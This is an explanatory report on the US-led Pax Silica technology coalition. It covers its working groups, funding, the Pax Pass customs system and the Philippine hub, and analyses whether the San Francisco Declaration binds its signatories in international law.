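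The last group, on SI security and resilience, could write a minimum standard for guarding data centres and model weights and have its members warn one another about attacks. In November 2023, British and American cyber agencies published guidelines for developing AI securely, with the support of agencies from 16 other countries. Of the ten signatories, only India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were not involved, although India and the Emirates are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States. Bringing those three up to the same standard would be a modest achievement.

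### What the governments left open

No published account names a chair, member, deadline, secretariat or budget for any of the groups, or explains how they would make decisions or whether they would report publicly.

The decision rule determines who has power. If every decision must be unanimous, Qatar can block a standard that the other nine want. If there is no rule, most of the influence goes to whoever calls the meetings and writes the first draft. So far, that has been the State Department.

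Panama and the Philippines, which are hosting the first two projects, did not sign in San Francisco, so they will have no seat in the working group on hubs if only the ten signatories can join.

By early December, the press had not reported a meeting of any of the groups. Less than three weeks had passed since the signing, so the lack of reports proves little. The bodies under the Indo-Pacific agreement first met about five months after it took effect, and they had a detailed legal text to work from.

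### The Pax Silica Fund

An American agency normally spends money in three stages. Congress appropriates the money in a law, the agency obligates it by signing a grant or contract, and the recipient draws payments as the work proceeds. Officials can announce a figure before any of these stages has happened.

Helberg said on 23 March 2026 that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The United States would run it, and the other participants would include Japan's SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi. Helberg's figure of as much as $1 trillion is the value of the assets the participants manage, not the amount they have promised to invest.

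Three days later the State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund of the same size, apparently with the same money, to support minerals, manufacturing and infrastructure. The department said only that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million, according to the official statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Helberg later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the fund was a great way to "leverage public dollars", meaning that a small public investment can attract a much larger private one. The fund would need that private money, because $250 million covers only a small fraction of the cost of an advanced chip factory.

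It is unclear how much of this money Congress has provided. President Trump signed the State Department's 2026 funding law on 3 February, seven weeks before the department announced the fund, according to *National Security, Dept. of State and Related Programs* in the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. Congress approved at least part of the money before Pax Silica existed. According to the August notice, the fund includes appropriations for the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in 2022 to support secure telecommunications and chip supply chains abroad, with $100 million a year for five years.

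| | Pax Silica Fund | Pax Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $250 million, March 2026 | $50 million, June 2026 |
| Appropriated | Partly, through the 2022 technology fund; total unclear | From the same technology fund, but "pending availability" |
| Obligated | Amount unknown | No confirmed award by 17 November |
| Spent | Amount unknown | No confirmed spending |

Adding the two announced figures would double-count the Pax Pass money, which the August notice describes as coming from the Pax Silica Fund. Pax Pass would then leave about $200 million of the fund for everything else.

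The explanatory statement for the 2026 law, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee, requires agencies to notify Congress's appropriations committees when moving money from one purpose to another, so the committees may know much more about the fund than the public does.

There has been less public questioning. Helberg was the only witness at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 24 February, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026). But the hearing took place a month before he announced the $250 million, and it drew attention to the conflict between courting allies and imposing tariffs on them.

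A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy for 2027 that covers Pax Silica, Bureaucracy Times reports. The request is in a committee statement, which is not law, and the department could satisfy it without naming any recipients of money. The fund may also have to compete for a smaller budget. The House has passed a bill that would give the State Department and related programmes $47.32 billion in 2027, 6% less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

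### Pax Pass and the Silicon Highway

Pax Pass is a planned system for checking AI-related cargo and speeding it through customs. The "Silicon Highway" is the State Department's name for the trade corridor the system would create, so the two names refer to one project and one sum of money. Only American companies, non-profits and universities could apply to build it. Work would begin in Panama, and the notice lists 20 other priority economies, including Taiwan and America's nine partners in San Francisco.

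Suppose a Japanese company sends transformers for a data centre through the Panama Canal to Texas. Under the plan in the notice, the system would work roughly like this:

1. The company submits the manifest and security filings that customs officers already require, and can add documents such as invoices. Software looks for inconsistencies and gives the shipment a risk score.
2. Inspectors X-ray and photograph the cargo. AI models check whether its density, quantity and appearance match what the company declared.
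3. If the goods pass, the company can join a register of trusted shippers, and customs officers in participating countries can process its cargo in a "Fast Lane".
4. The system records the cargo's progress in a log of cryptographically signed entries, from the freight facility to the destination port.

A cryptographic signature shows who made an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry was true. If someone packs ordinary computers and declares AI servers, or the reverse, the log will preserve the false declaration, so the X-rays and photographs in the second step matter more than the cryptography.

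The log also stops at the destination port, so it would miss chips that smugglers buy legally and resell after delivery. One of the notice's general aims extends tracking to "end-use deployment", but its more detailed objectives don't explain how to follow a server beyond the port.

Panama is a slightly odd place to start, since advanced chips mostly travel by air. But traders in its Colón Free Zone import goods and re-export them around Latin America, and a middleman there could relabel a crate.

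The State Department also wants to offer an alternative to what it calls strategic competitors' "insecure national transportation and logistics platform". This almost certainly means LOGINK, a Chinese state system that collects shipping data from ports in China and abroad. American officials worry that Beijing can use it to see who is shipping what to whom.

Pax Pass would collect much the same information for an American-led system. The department would approve every foreign participant and keep the right to use the intellectual property. Bureaucracy Times asks who would have access to the data, how accurate the AI would be and how companies could correct mistakes. Customs officers would still make the decisions under their national laws. But a small freight company with a wrongly high risk score could lose its customers to competitors in the Fast Lane, so it would need a quick way to appeal.

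The department moved fast at first, publishing the call for applications on 12 August and closing it on 20 August. The U.S. Department of State said the required federal registration could take "several weeks", so in practice only organisations that had already registered could compete. The department planned to start work on 30 September.

Seven weeks after that date, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or begun work. An award may exist without appearing in public records. The federal grants website listed the programme's estimated funding as $0, but the figure in the notice was about $50 million. The discrepancy could be a clerical error.

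The $50 million has to cover both Panama and any expansion. Split evenly among all 21 economies, it would come to about $2.4 million each, so most would probably have to pay for much of the system themselves. The department prefers projects that finish within 24 months and expects someone other than the US government to fund the system after that.

The notice at least requires the contractor to provide counts of shipments screened, precleared and flagged, quarterly updates, and evaluations at the start, middle and end. The department will also follow up six and twelve months after the award ends. No one has promised nearly as much monitoring for the five working groups, though the notice includes no commitment to publish the results.

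### The Philippine hub

The largest project under the Pax Silica name is an industrial hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) gives its planned area as about 3,000 football fields, which is about 16 square kilometres if the fields are American. Philippine government estimates put its water use at up to 90 million litres a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

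President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defended the hub in his State of the Nation address on 27 July, promising it would bring "quality jobs" and revive the economy, according to Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. It is planned as a centre for advanced manufacturing and logistics. In June Helberg said, apparently of this hub, that he hoped it would be the first of "a handful of such zones" in partner countries. The hub is therefore the best available example of what the working group on security hubs might promote.

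More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested against the plan, Maxwell reports. Farmers, students and activists say the hub could strain the supply of water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila on 13 August. Large AI projects are also unpopular in California, where San Francisco and Oakland approved temporary bans on new data centres in October, a month before the ten governments met in San Francisco.

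Critics also fear that the hub would erode Philippine sovereignty. New Clark City stands on land that was part of the American military reservation around Clark Air Base until 1991, so an American-backed zone there was likely to revive old arguments. An ordinary Philippine economic zone offers tax and customs privileges, but Philippine law still applies inside it. The constitution bars foreigners from owning land, so foreign companies would have to lease their sites.

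The hub's legal status therefore depends on the terms, which would determine whose courts settle a dispute, whether Philippine labour and environmental inspectors can enter freely, and whether the government can remove a tenant. Seth reports that Helberg responded to the fears about jurisdiction in a July interview and gave the Philippines a commitment. His personal assurance is welcome, but the lease could run for decades and he may leave office long before it ends. The same commitment in a published contract would be worth much more to the people living nearby.

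The San Francisco Declaration does not help them directly, because the Philippines did not sign it. The ten governments could still use their working group to set conditions for any hub carrying the Pax Silica name, such as publishing the lease, measuring the available water before construction and getting the consent of Indigenous residents. The Philippine hub is supposed to be the first of several, so it would be sensible to settle these conditions before choosing the next site.

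### Does a light structure act faster?

Helberg told the June summit that Pax Silica was "designed to be an action platform. Not another international bureaucracy." Partners would solve problems together, test ideas and expand the ones that worked. There is a good case for this approach. A treaty organisation needs ratification, a headquarters and a budget formula, and the chips it was meant to protect would be out of date by the time ten parliaments had approved it. A small group of officials can also start with countries that are ready and let the rest join later.

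The United States tried something similar in 2003, when it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to help governments stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related parts. The initiative has no treaty or secretariat, and American officials liked to call it an activity rather than an organisation. More than 100 states now support it. Within months of the launch, Germany and Italy diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, but people still dispute whether the initiative deserves the credit. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised American agencies for lacking indicators to measure the initiative's results.

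Pax Silica's record on speed is mixed. The State Department closed applications for Pax Pass eight weeks after announcing it, which is very quick for a government, but the working groups promised in January were not proposed until November. Bean, who supports the initiative, finds "few tangible outcomes to date" beyond a partnership on AI opportunity, the Foundry School and Pax Pass. The Elcano Royal Institute is harsher, saying the founding declaration introduced no new semiconductor policies and gave a grand framing to work already under way.

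The groups have no chair or deadline, so nobody is clearly at fault if one never meets. American lawmakers can at least question Helberg and withhold money. A member of the Japanese or Indian parliament who wants to know what the security group has agreed would have to find out which ministry attends, and that ministry may not be free to answer. The Philippine protesters have even less recourse, since the declaration's signatories can say that the hub is a matter for the Philippine and American governments.

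Accountability need not slow the groups down much. Each could publish the names of its chair and members and one task with a deadline, then report once a year on what it had finished and spent. A couple of officials could write that report in a week, without a secretariat.

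## What the declaration obliges its signatories to do

If the working groups never meet, the ten governments that signed the declaration could have a legal complaint only if it is a treaty rather than a political commitment. A treaty is binding under international law. A state that breaks one must stop doing so and repair the damage, and the other parties may suspend some of their own obligations in response. A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. If one government breaks it, the others can protest, withdraw favours or trust that government less in future.

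Radar Digital describes the San Francisco Declaration as political cooperation, without the legal obligations of a treaty. That is probably right, but a news report can't settle the question, and other press accounts use stronger language. Deccan Chronicle writes that the partners "agree" to treat the protection of supply chains as a shared endeavour, but in the sentence that ANI quotes, they only "affirm" that it is one, which is the kind of difference lawyers consider significant.

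### How to tell a treaty from a political commitment

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". Whether a document is titled a "declaration" or an "agreement" does not determine whether it is a treaty. The United States and India have not joined the convention, but both accept much of it as customary law.

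The main test of whether a declaration is legally binding is whether the governments intended it to be. Judges infer this from the words and the circumstances, and they give little weight to what a minister says afterwards. One of the leading cases involved Qatar, which signed the San Francisco Declaration. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. Qatar later relied on the minutes to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to sign a binding agreement. The court ruled in 1994 that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments the governments had accepted and did not merely record a discussion.

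The court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1978, when it rejected Greece's argument that a joint communiqué obliged Turkey to accept its jurisdiction. In the communiqué, the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had said that the court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf.

Lawyers therefore look for several signs together. The table shows how they apply to the Lithuanian government's copy of the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* and to press accounts of the San Francisco text.

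| Sign | In a typical treaty | Founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "Shall", "undertake", "agree" | "Believe", "seek", "intend" | "Affirm" in the one sentence ANI quotes in full |
| Name for the signatories | "Parties" | "We" | "Participant", "aligned partners" |
| Entry into force | A date or a number of ratifications | No clause | None reported |
| Dispute settlement | Consultations, arbitration or a court | No clause | None reported |
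| Withdrawal | A notice period | No clause | None reported |
| Registration with the United Nations | Required by the UN Charter | No clause | None reported |
| Ratification | Often, by a parliament or head of state | No clause | None reported |

None of these signs is decisive. A treaty with no clause on entry into force takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented, and signing can be enough to express consent. Many treaties also lack clauses on disputes or withdrawal, and the Vienna Convention supplies default rules for leaving them.

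Registration is also a weak sign of whether a text is binding. An unregistered treaty still binds, although a government that fails to register it cannot rely on it before the United Nations. Governments can remove the doubt by stating in a text that it does not qualify for registration, as 35 states did in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement on security and human rights in Europe. No account of the San Francisco Declaration mentions such a statement.

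The lack of ratification does not by itself show that the declaration is non-binding, particularly for the United States. In American constitutional law, a "treaty" needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents conclude many binding agreements without it.

The word "participant" suggests that the declaration is not legally binding. British government guidance tells officials to write "participants" and avoid "shall" in a non-binding text, and to write "parties" in a treaty. Diplomats from ten foreign ministries would have known this convention, so they probably chose the word deliberately.

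### Beliefs, intentions and promises

The founding declaration has 18 sentences, and "we" is the subject of every one. This makes it easy to sort them by verb.

| What the governments do | Verbs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| State a belief | Recognize (3), believe (4), understand (2) | 9 |
| State an aim or intention | Seek (2), declare a vision, encourage, support, intend, pursue | 7 |
| Affirm a "shared commitment" | Affirm | 1 |
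| Make a promise | "Will endeavor" | 1 |

Nine of the declaration's sentences state beliefs, which a government cannot breach by doing nothing. In the sentence on enforcement, for example, the governments "understand the importance of cooperation" on protecting sensitive technologies. A government that neglected this cooperation would be inconsistent, but it would not be breaking a commitment.

A statement of intention is a little stronger, because a government that never had the intention was insincere when it signed. But it can change its mind later. The wording also gives the governments discretion. For example, they "intend" to strengthen security cooperation by "taking complementary actions as appropriate", and each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

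The governments affirm a "shared commitment" to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". These goals are so broad that a government could probably defend almost any policy under one of them, even though the wording sounds like a promise.

The nearest thing to an obligation in the declaration is a sentence saying that the governments "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They promise only to try, and because access is limited to "trusted" partners, the supplier can decide who benefits. The commitment falls mainly on the United States, because American companies hold most of the technology that partners want. The partners made no equally clear promise in return.

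The San Francisco declaration's verbs are harder to classify because most of them come from ANI's paraphrase. According to the Times of Oman report, the ten governments recognise the importance of addressing coercion and disruption, emphasise that reducing dependencies is essential, and underscore the importance of access to new technologies. These are all statements of belief. The proposal for working groups and the call for stronger enforcement of national policies are closer to intentions.

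The closest thing to a promise is ANI's statement that the declaration commits the countries to "work together to safeguard these strategic assets". If the official text also says the governments "commit" to this, they have made a political promise, but a vague one, since even minimal contact might count as working together. "Commit" may well be ANI's word rather than the declaration's. The European Commission also used "committing" in its public notice about signing the founding declaration, three weeks after telling the member states that the text was not binding.

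The sentence that ANI quotes in full, about a shared endeavour and the vigilance of all, mostly affirms beliefs. Only the last part, in which the governments "engage in this common cause as aligned partners", describes something they are doing, and it sets no next step or deadline for any government.

### The governments' own descriptions

Two days after the first summit, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called the founding text "a non-binding Pax Silica Declaration" (MDDI, 2025). Singapore has signed both declarations, so this is evidence of how one of the ten understands such texts.

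Before the EU joined, the European Commission told the member states that the founding declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU's regulatory autonomy untouched, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. It added that taking part would not affect the EU's laws on exporting dual-use goods or screening foreign investment. The Commission had asked the United States about the nature of the initiative and received answers, which probably informed its statement.

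This supports the view that the San Francisco text is also political, but doesn't prove it. The statement was about the earlier, milder document. The EU was not among the ten that signed in November, and one signatory's understanding does not determine what the others intended.

The Commission also had a reason to prefer this answer. *Binding Without Debating* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog, a German blog about constitutional law, points out that a binding agreement on the same subjects would have needed the European Parliament's consent. The EU had settled on the non-binding label before it knew what the talks would produce. In March, member states were already considering whether to let the Commission negotiate a "non-binding legal instrument", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expected to receive green light from Member States*.

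Other descriptions are vaguer. The introduction to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) calls the text "an agreement to partner", and ITIF (2026) calls it a framework. A court would give little weight to either phrase, but it would probably notice that two signatories had called the founding declaration non-binding and that no other government is known to have objected.

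### Does any legal duty remain?

The case that the San Francisco Declaration creates no legal duty has four premises:

1. A written text creates treaty obligations only if the governments meant to bind themselves in international law.
2. The wording and the circumstances show whether they did.
3. The wording and circumstances of this declaration show no such intention.
4. No other rule of international law turns the declaration into a duty.

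Few lawyers would dispute the first two. The third is well supported but depends on the official wording. If the governments wrote that they "shall establish" the working groups, that sentence might bind them even though the rest does not. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that they used that wording.

Most objections concern the last premise. One is that states must carry out their treaties in good faith, so it seems odd that they could sign a solemn text and then ignore it. But the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that good faith does not create obligations where none exist. It governs how a state performs a duty it already has.

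A better version of the objection is that a state can bind itself by a one-sided promise, but the American promise of access to technology probably doesn't bind the United States in this way. In 1974 the same court ruled that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific because its president and ministers had publicly said it would, even though there was no treaty. France had said something definite about its own conduct, while the founding governments only promised to "endeavor". An American statement that Japan could buy a particular chip without a licence until 2030 would be much closer to the French case.

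A partner that relied on the declaration might also invoke estoppel, a rule that sometimes prevents a state from going back on a clear statement if another state has relied on it and suffered as a result. For example, the United Arab Emirates might spend billions on a data centre because it expects a steady supply of American chips, and Washington might then stop the exports. Bolivia made a similar argument against Chile, which had said for decades that it was willing to discuss Bolivia's access to the sea, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Chile had no duty to negotiate. The Emirates' case would be even weaker because it would rest on the words "endeavor" and "trusted". The Emirates would do better to negotiate firm terms in the chip contracts and export licences.

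The most promising argument that the declaration has legal effect is that a court could use it to interpret a treaty. Many trade and investment treaties let a government break their rules to protect its "essential security interests". In San Francisco the ten governments agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security. If Japan restricted an Australian company's purchase of a chip supplier, Japan could cite that statement as evidence that both countries read the exception broadly. Australia would reply that the declaration doesn't mention their trade treaties, and a court might side with either country.

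The declaration would carry much less weight against a Chinese company, because China never signed it. If Australia cancelled the lease of Darwin's port and the Chinese tenant brought a claim under a treaty between Australia and China, Australia could cite the declaration only to show that its security concern was genuine and that others shared it.

The declaration could therefore influence how a court interprets an existing duty, but it would not create new duties, so the fourth premise still holds.

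### How a political text becomes law

A non-binding text can still lead to prison sentences if governments write its terms into national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document isn't a treaty, and no member can sue another for ignoring its list of dual-use goods. But national laws contain the list, and governments can prosecute exporters who break those laws.

Governments can write the same non-binding decision into law years apart. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added certain software for breaking into computers and phones to their export control list. The change was law in Germany and the rest of the EU by the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in May 2015, but security researchers objected that it would stop them from warning one another about software flaws. American negotiators obtained narrower wording from Wassenaar in 2017, and the department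 did not publish a workable rule until October 2021, nearly seven years after the EU acted.

The San Francisco Declaration could work the same way. The working group on SI security might recommend controls on a type of laser that chip-printing machines need. Japan could add the laser to its control list, and a company in Osaka would then need a licence to export it. If India did nothing, Indian companies could keep selling theirs, and India would have broken no law. 凤凰网 notes that the declaration has not directly created a legally binding system of joint export restrictions on China, and that any specific policies depend on what the participants agree later.

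Governments can also use their own laws to reward partners that adopt similar rules. When the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some chip-making tools in September 2024, it waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls, including Japan and the United Kingdom. American investment-screening law similarly exempts some Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand investors from parts of the process, provided their governments screen foreign purchases properly.

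These rules show how the declaration's definitions could gain force without being amended. Congress or the Commerce Department could offer easier licences to any country that protects "sensitive technologies" as the declaration defines them. The definition would still not bind any other country, but a country that ignored it would not qualify for the easier licences.

The declaration could matter in investment screening even without a new law. British ministers reviewing the sale of a port operator could cite its concern about hostile control as one of their reasons, and a judge would probably accept that as relevant. The buyer could still win in court if the ministers had no evidence of a risk.

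### The binding clause in Malaysia's trade agreement

Seven weeks before the first Pax Silica summit, the United States signed a trade agreement with Malaysia that included a binding clause on economic security. Under the clause, signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 as part of the agreement, the United States can notify Malaysia of an import restriction it has imposed on another country for security reasons. After discussions, Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timetable for doing so. The United States can also end the agreement and restore its earlier tariffs if Malaysia makes a new trade deal with a country that threatens essential American interests.

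In Malaysia's clause, "shall" imposes a duty, "equivalent restrictive effect" gives a way to measure compliance, and the tariffs provide a penalty. According to published accounts, the San Francisco Declaration has none of these. Malaysia's clause has some flexibility because it applies to "shared" security concerns, and the Malaysian government told critics that it would not have to copy every American measure.

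It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. It could take effect only after the two governments had notified each other that they had completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Malaysia had negotiated to reduce, which removed much of Malaysia's reason to go ahead. The agreement's wording still shows what the ten governments chose to leave out of the declaration.

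### Does the State Department have to tell Congress?

American presidents sometimes prefer informal texts because these attract less scrutiny at home. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress all international agreements in force that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. Since a 2022 amendment, the Secretary must also submit "qualifying non-binding instruments", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

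A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if a leader of one of the two foreign affairs committees asks about it in writing. The State Department makes the first judgement about significance, but a written request from a committee chair overrides a refusal. Some defence and intelligence arrangements are exempt. The San Francisco Declaration very likely qualifies, because the department presents it as the common baseline for a coalition.

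The law would mainly give Congress an explanation of the legal authority behind the declaration, since the department has already published the text. It would not give Congress a veto. The filing could also help settle the declaration's status. If the department reports it as a non-binding instrument, the government that convened the signing will have put that view on record.

### Three possible breaches

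The declaration is almost certainly not a treaty, so none of the following would break international law, though it could still break a political promise.

A signatory might leave a Chinese company in charge of a port such as Darwin or Haifa, which would be a first test of what the declaration requires. According to ANI, the governments call for stronger enforcement of *national* policies against undue control. Australia's 2023 review found no need to cancel the Darwin lease, so Australia could argue that keeping it is consistent with its own policy. Its partners could reply that a "shared endeavour" requires it to consider their security too. That seems a fair reason to expect Australia to listen to them, but not to end the lease. If the Australian security service warned of a serious threat and the government ignored it, however, Australia would be failing to enforce its own policy.

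A refusal to match an American export control is easier to judge. Singapore already says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and nothing reported from San Francisco contradicts that. Refusing to copy an American ban on selling a certain chip to China would disappoint Washington, but Singapore would not be breaking its word, because the ban is not Singaporean policy. If its customs officers knowingly let smugglers use false documents, though, Singapore would be neglecting its own laws, and its partners would have good reason to say it had broken the promise of vigilance. Under the clause in the Malaysian agreement, even an open refusal to match an American measure could be a breach.

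The hardest case for the coalition is the United States selling advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, a month after President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences by default for chips of about that power and began reviewing applications case by case. Its conditions included testing in the United States and a limit on volume. The United States has changed its policy on such chips repeatedly, but what the declaration requires here doesn't depend on the details of the current rule.

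A licensed sale is not theft or illicit transfer. It might be "acquisition by hostile actors" if the buyer works with the Chinese military, and the H200 is powerful enough to be a sensitive technology under the definition. But the United States has to enforce its own policy, and a licence is part of that policy, so the sale is not formally a breach.

The sales do more political damage than either of the other cases. A Japanese company that has given up Chinese customers at Washington's request will not think Nvidia's licence justifies them. American officials can argue that selling older chips keeps China dependent on American technology, which would serve the same goal. A partner could make the same argument about its own exports, and the declaration gives the United States no better right to make it.

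### Little substance, or pressure that works?

The Elcano Royal Institute called the founding text "a declaration of shared principles — still without an implementation mechanism", and Science and Technology Daily quotes this description with approval. The founding text's verbs support the description, and the San Francisco text has so far added only a proposal for working groups. On this view, the declaration changes very little because a government can do almost anything and remain in good standing.

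Bean sees the looseness as a strength because the United States can combine a flexible declaration with separate bilateral agreements that draw on what each partner does best. If it does, the firm obligations, including any that Qatar or India takes on, will be in those agreements rather than in the declaration.

Political texts have sometimes changed how governments behave. After the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, dissidents in Moscow set up a group in 1976 to record Soviet violations of the human rights provisions, and Western governments raised the violations at follow-up meetings for years. But the Helsinki text contained fairly specific promises, and its signatories had agreed to meet again to review them. A critic of Australia or Singapore would find little to cite in the San Francisco Declaration, and for now there is no follow-up meeting where a complaint could be raised.

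Access to technology is a stronger form of pressure. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that Helberg promoted the American AI Exports Program as an effort to share the benefits of American AI "with partners around the world". A government could easily conclude that it should stay a partner to keep that access. In May 2026, Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter on AI policy, that access to the most advanced AI would soon be "scarce and selective", which would increase the pressure.

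Verfassungsblog argues that this can constrain members as effectively as a treaty, because governments that pay into the Pax Silica Fund would find it awkward to stop, workers trained at the Foundry School would bring home American standards, and countries outside the group might seem less reliable as customers. The point about the fund is weak so far, since the $250 million is American money, and a few seminars at Stanford will not reshape any country's industry. The fear of exclusion is more serious, especially after the State Department told governments in an August letter to choose a side.

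But the pressure comes from American control of the technology, and it would exist without the declaration. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's machines in 2023, more than two years before Pax Silica began. Signing doesn't reliably secure access, as the partners learned in June when Washington cut their citizens off from Anthropic's newest models. The declaration probably makes a request from Washington harder to refuse, because an American official can remind a partner of what it signed, but it gives the partner much less leverage in return.

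According to Agence Europe, the European Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that a separate document, the August 2025 joint statement by the EU and the United States, guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. The Commission still planned to ask the US government to confirm this.
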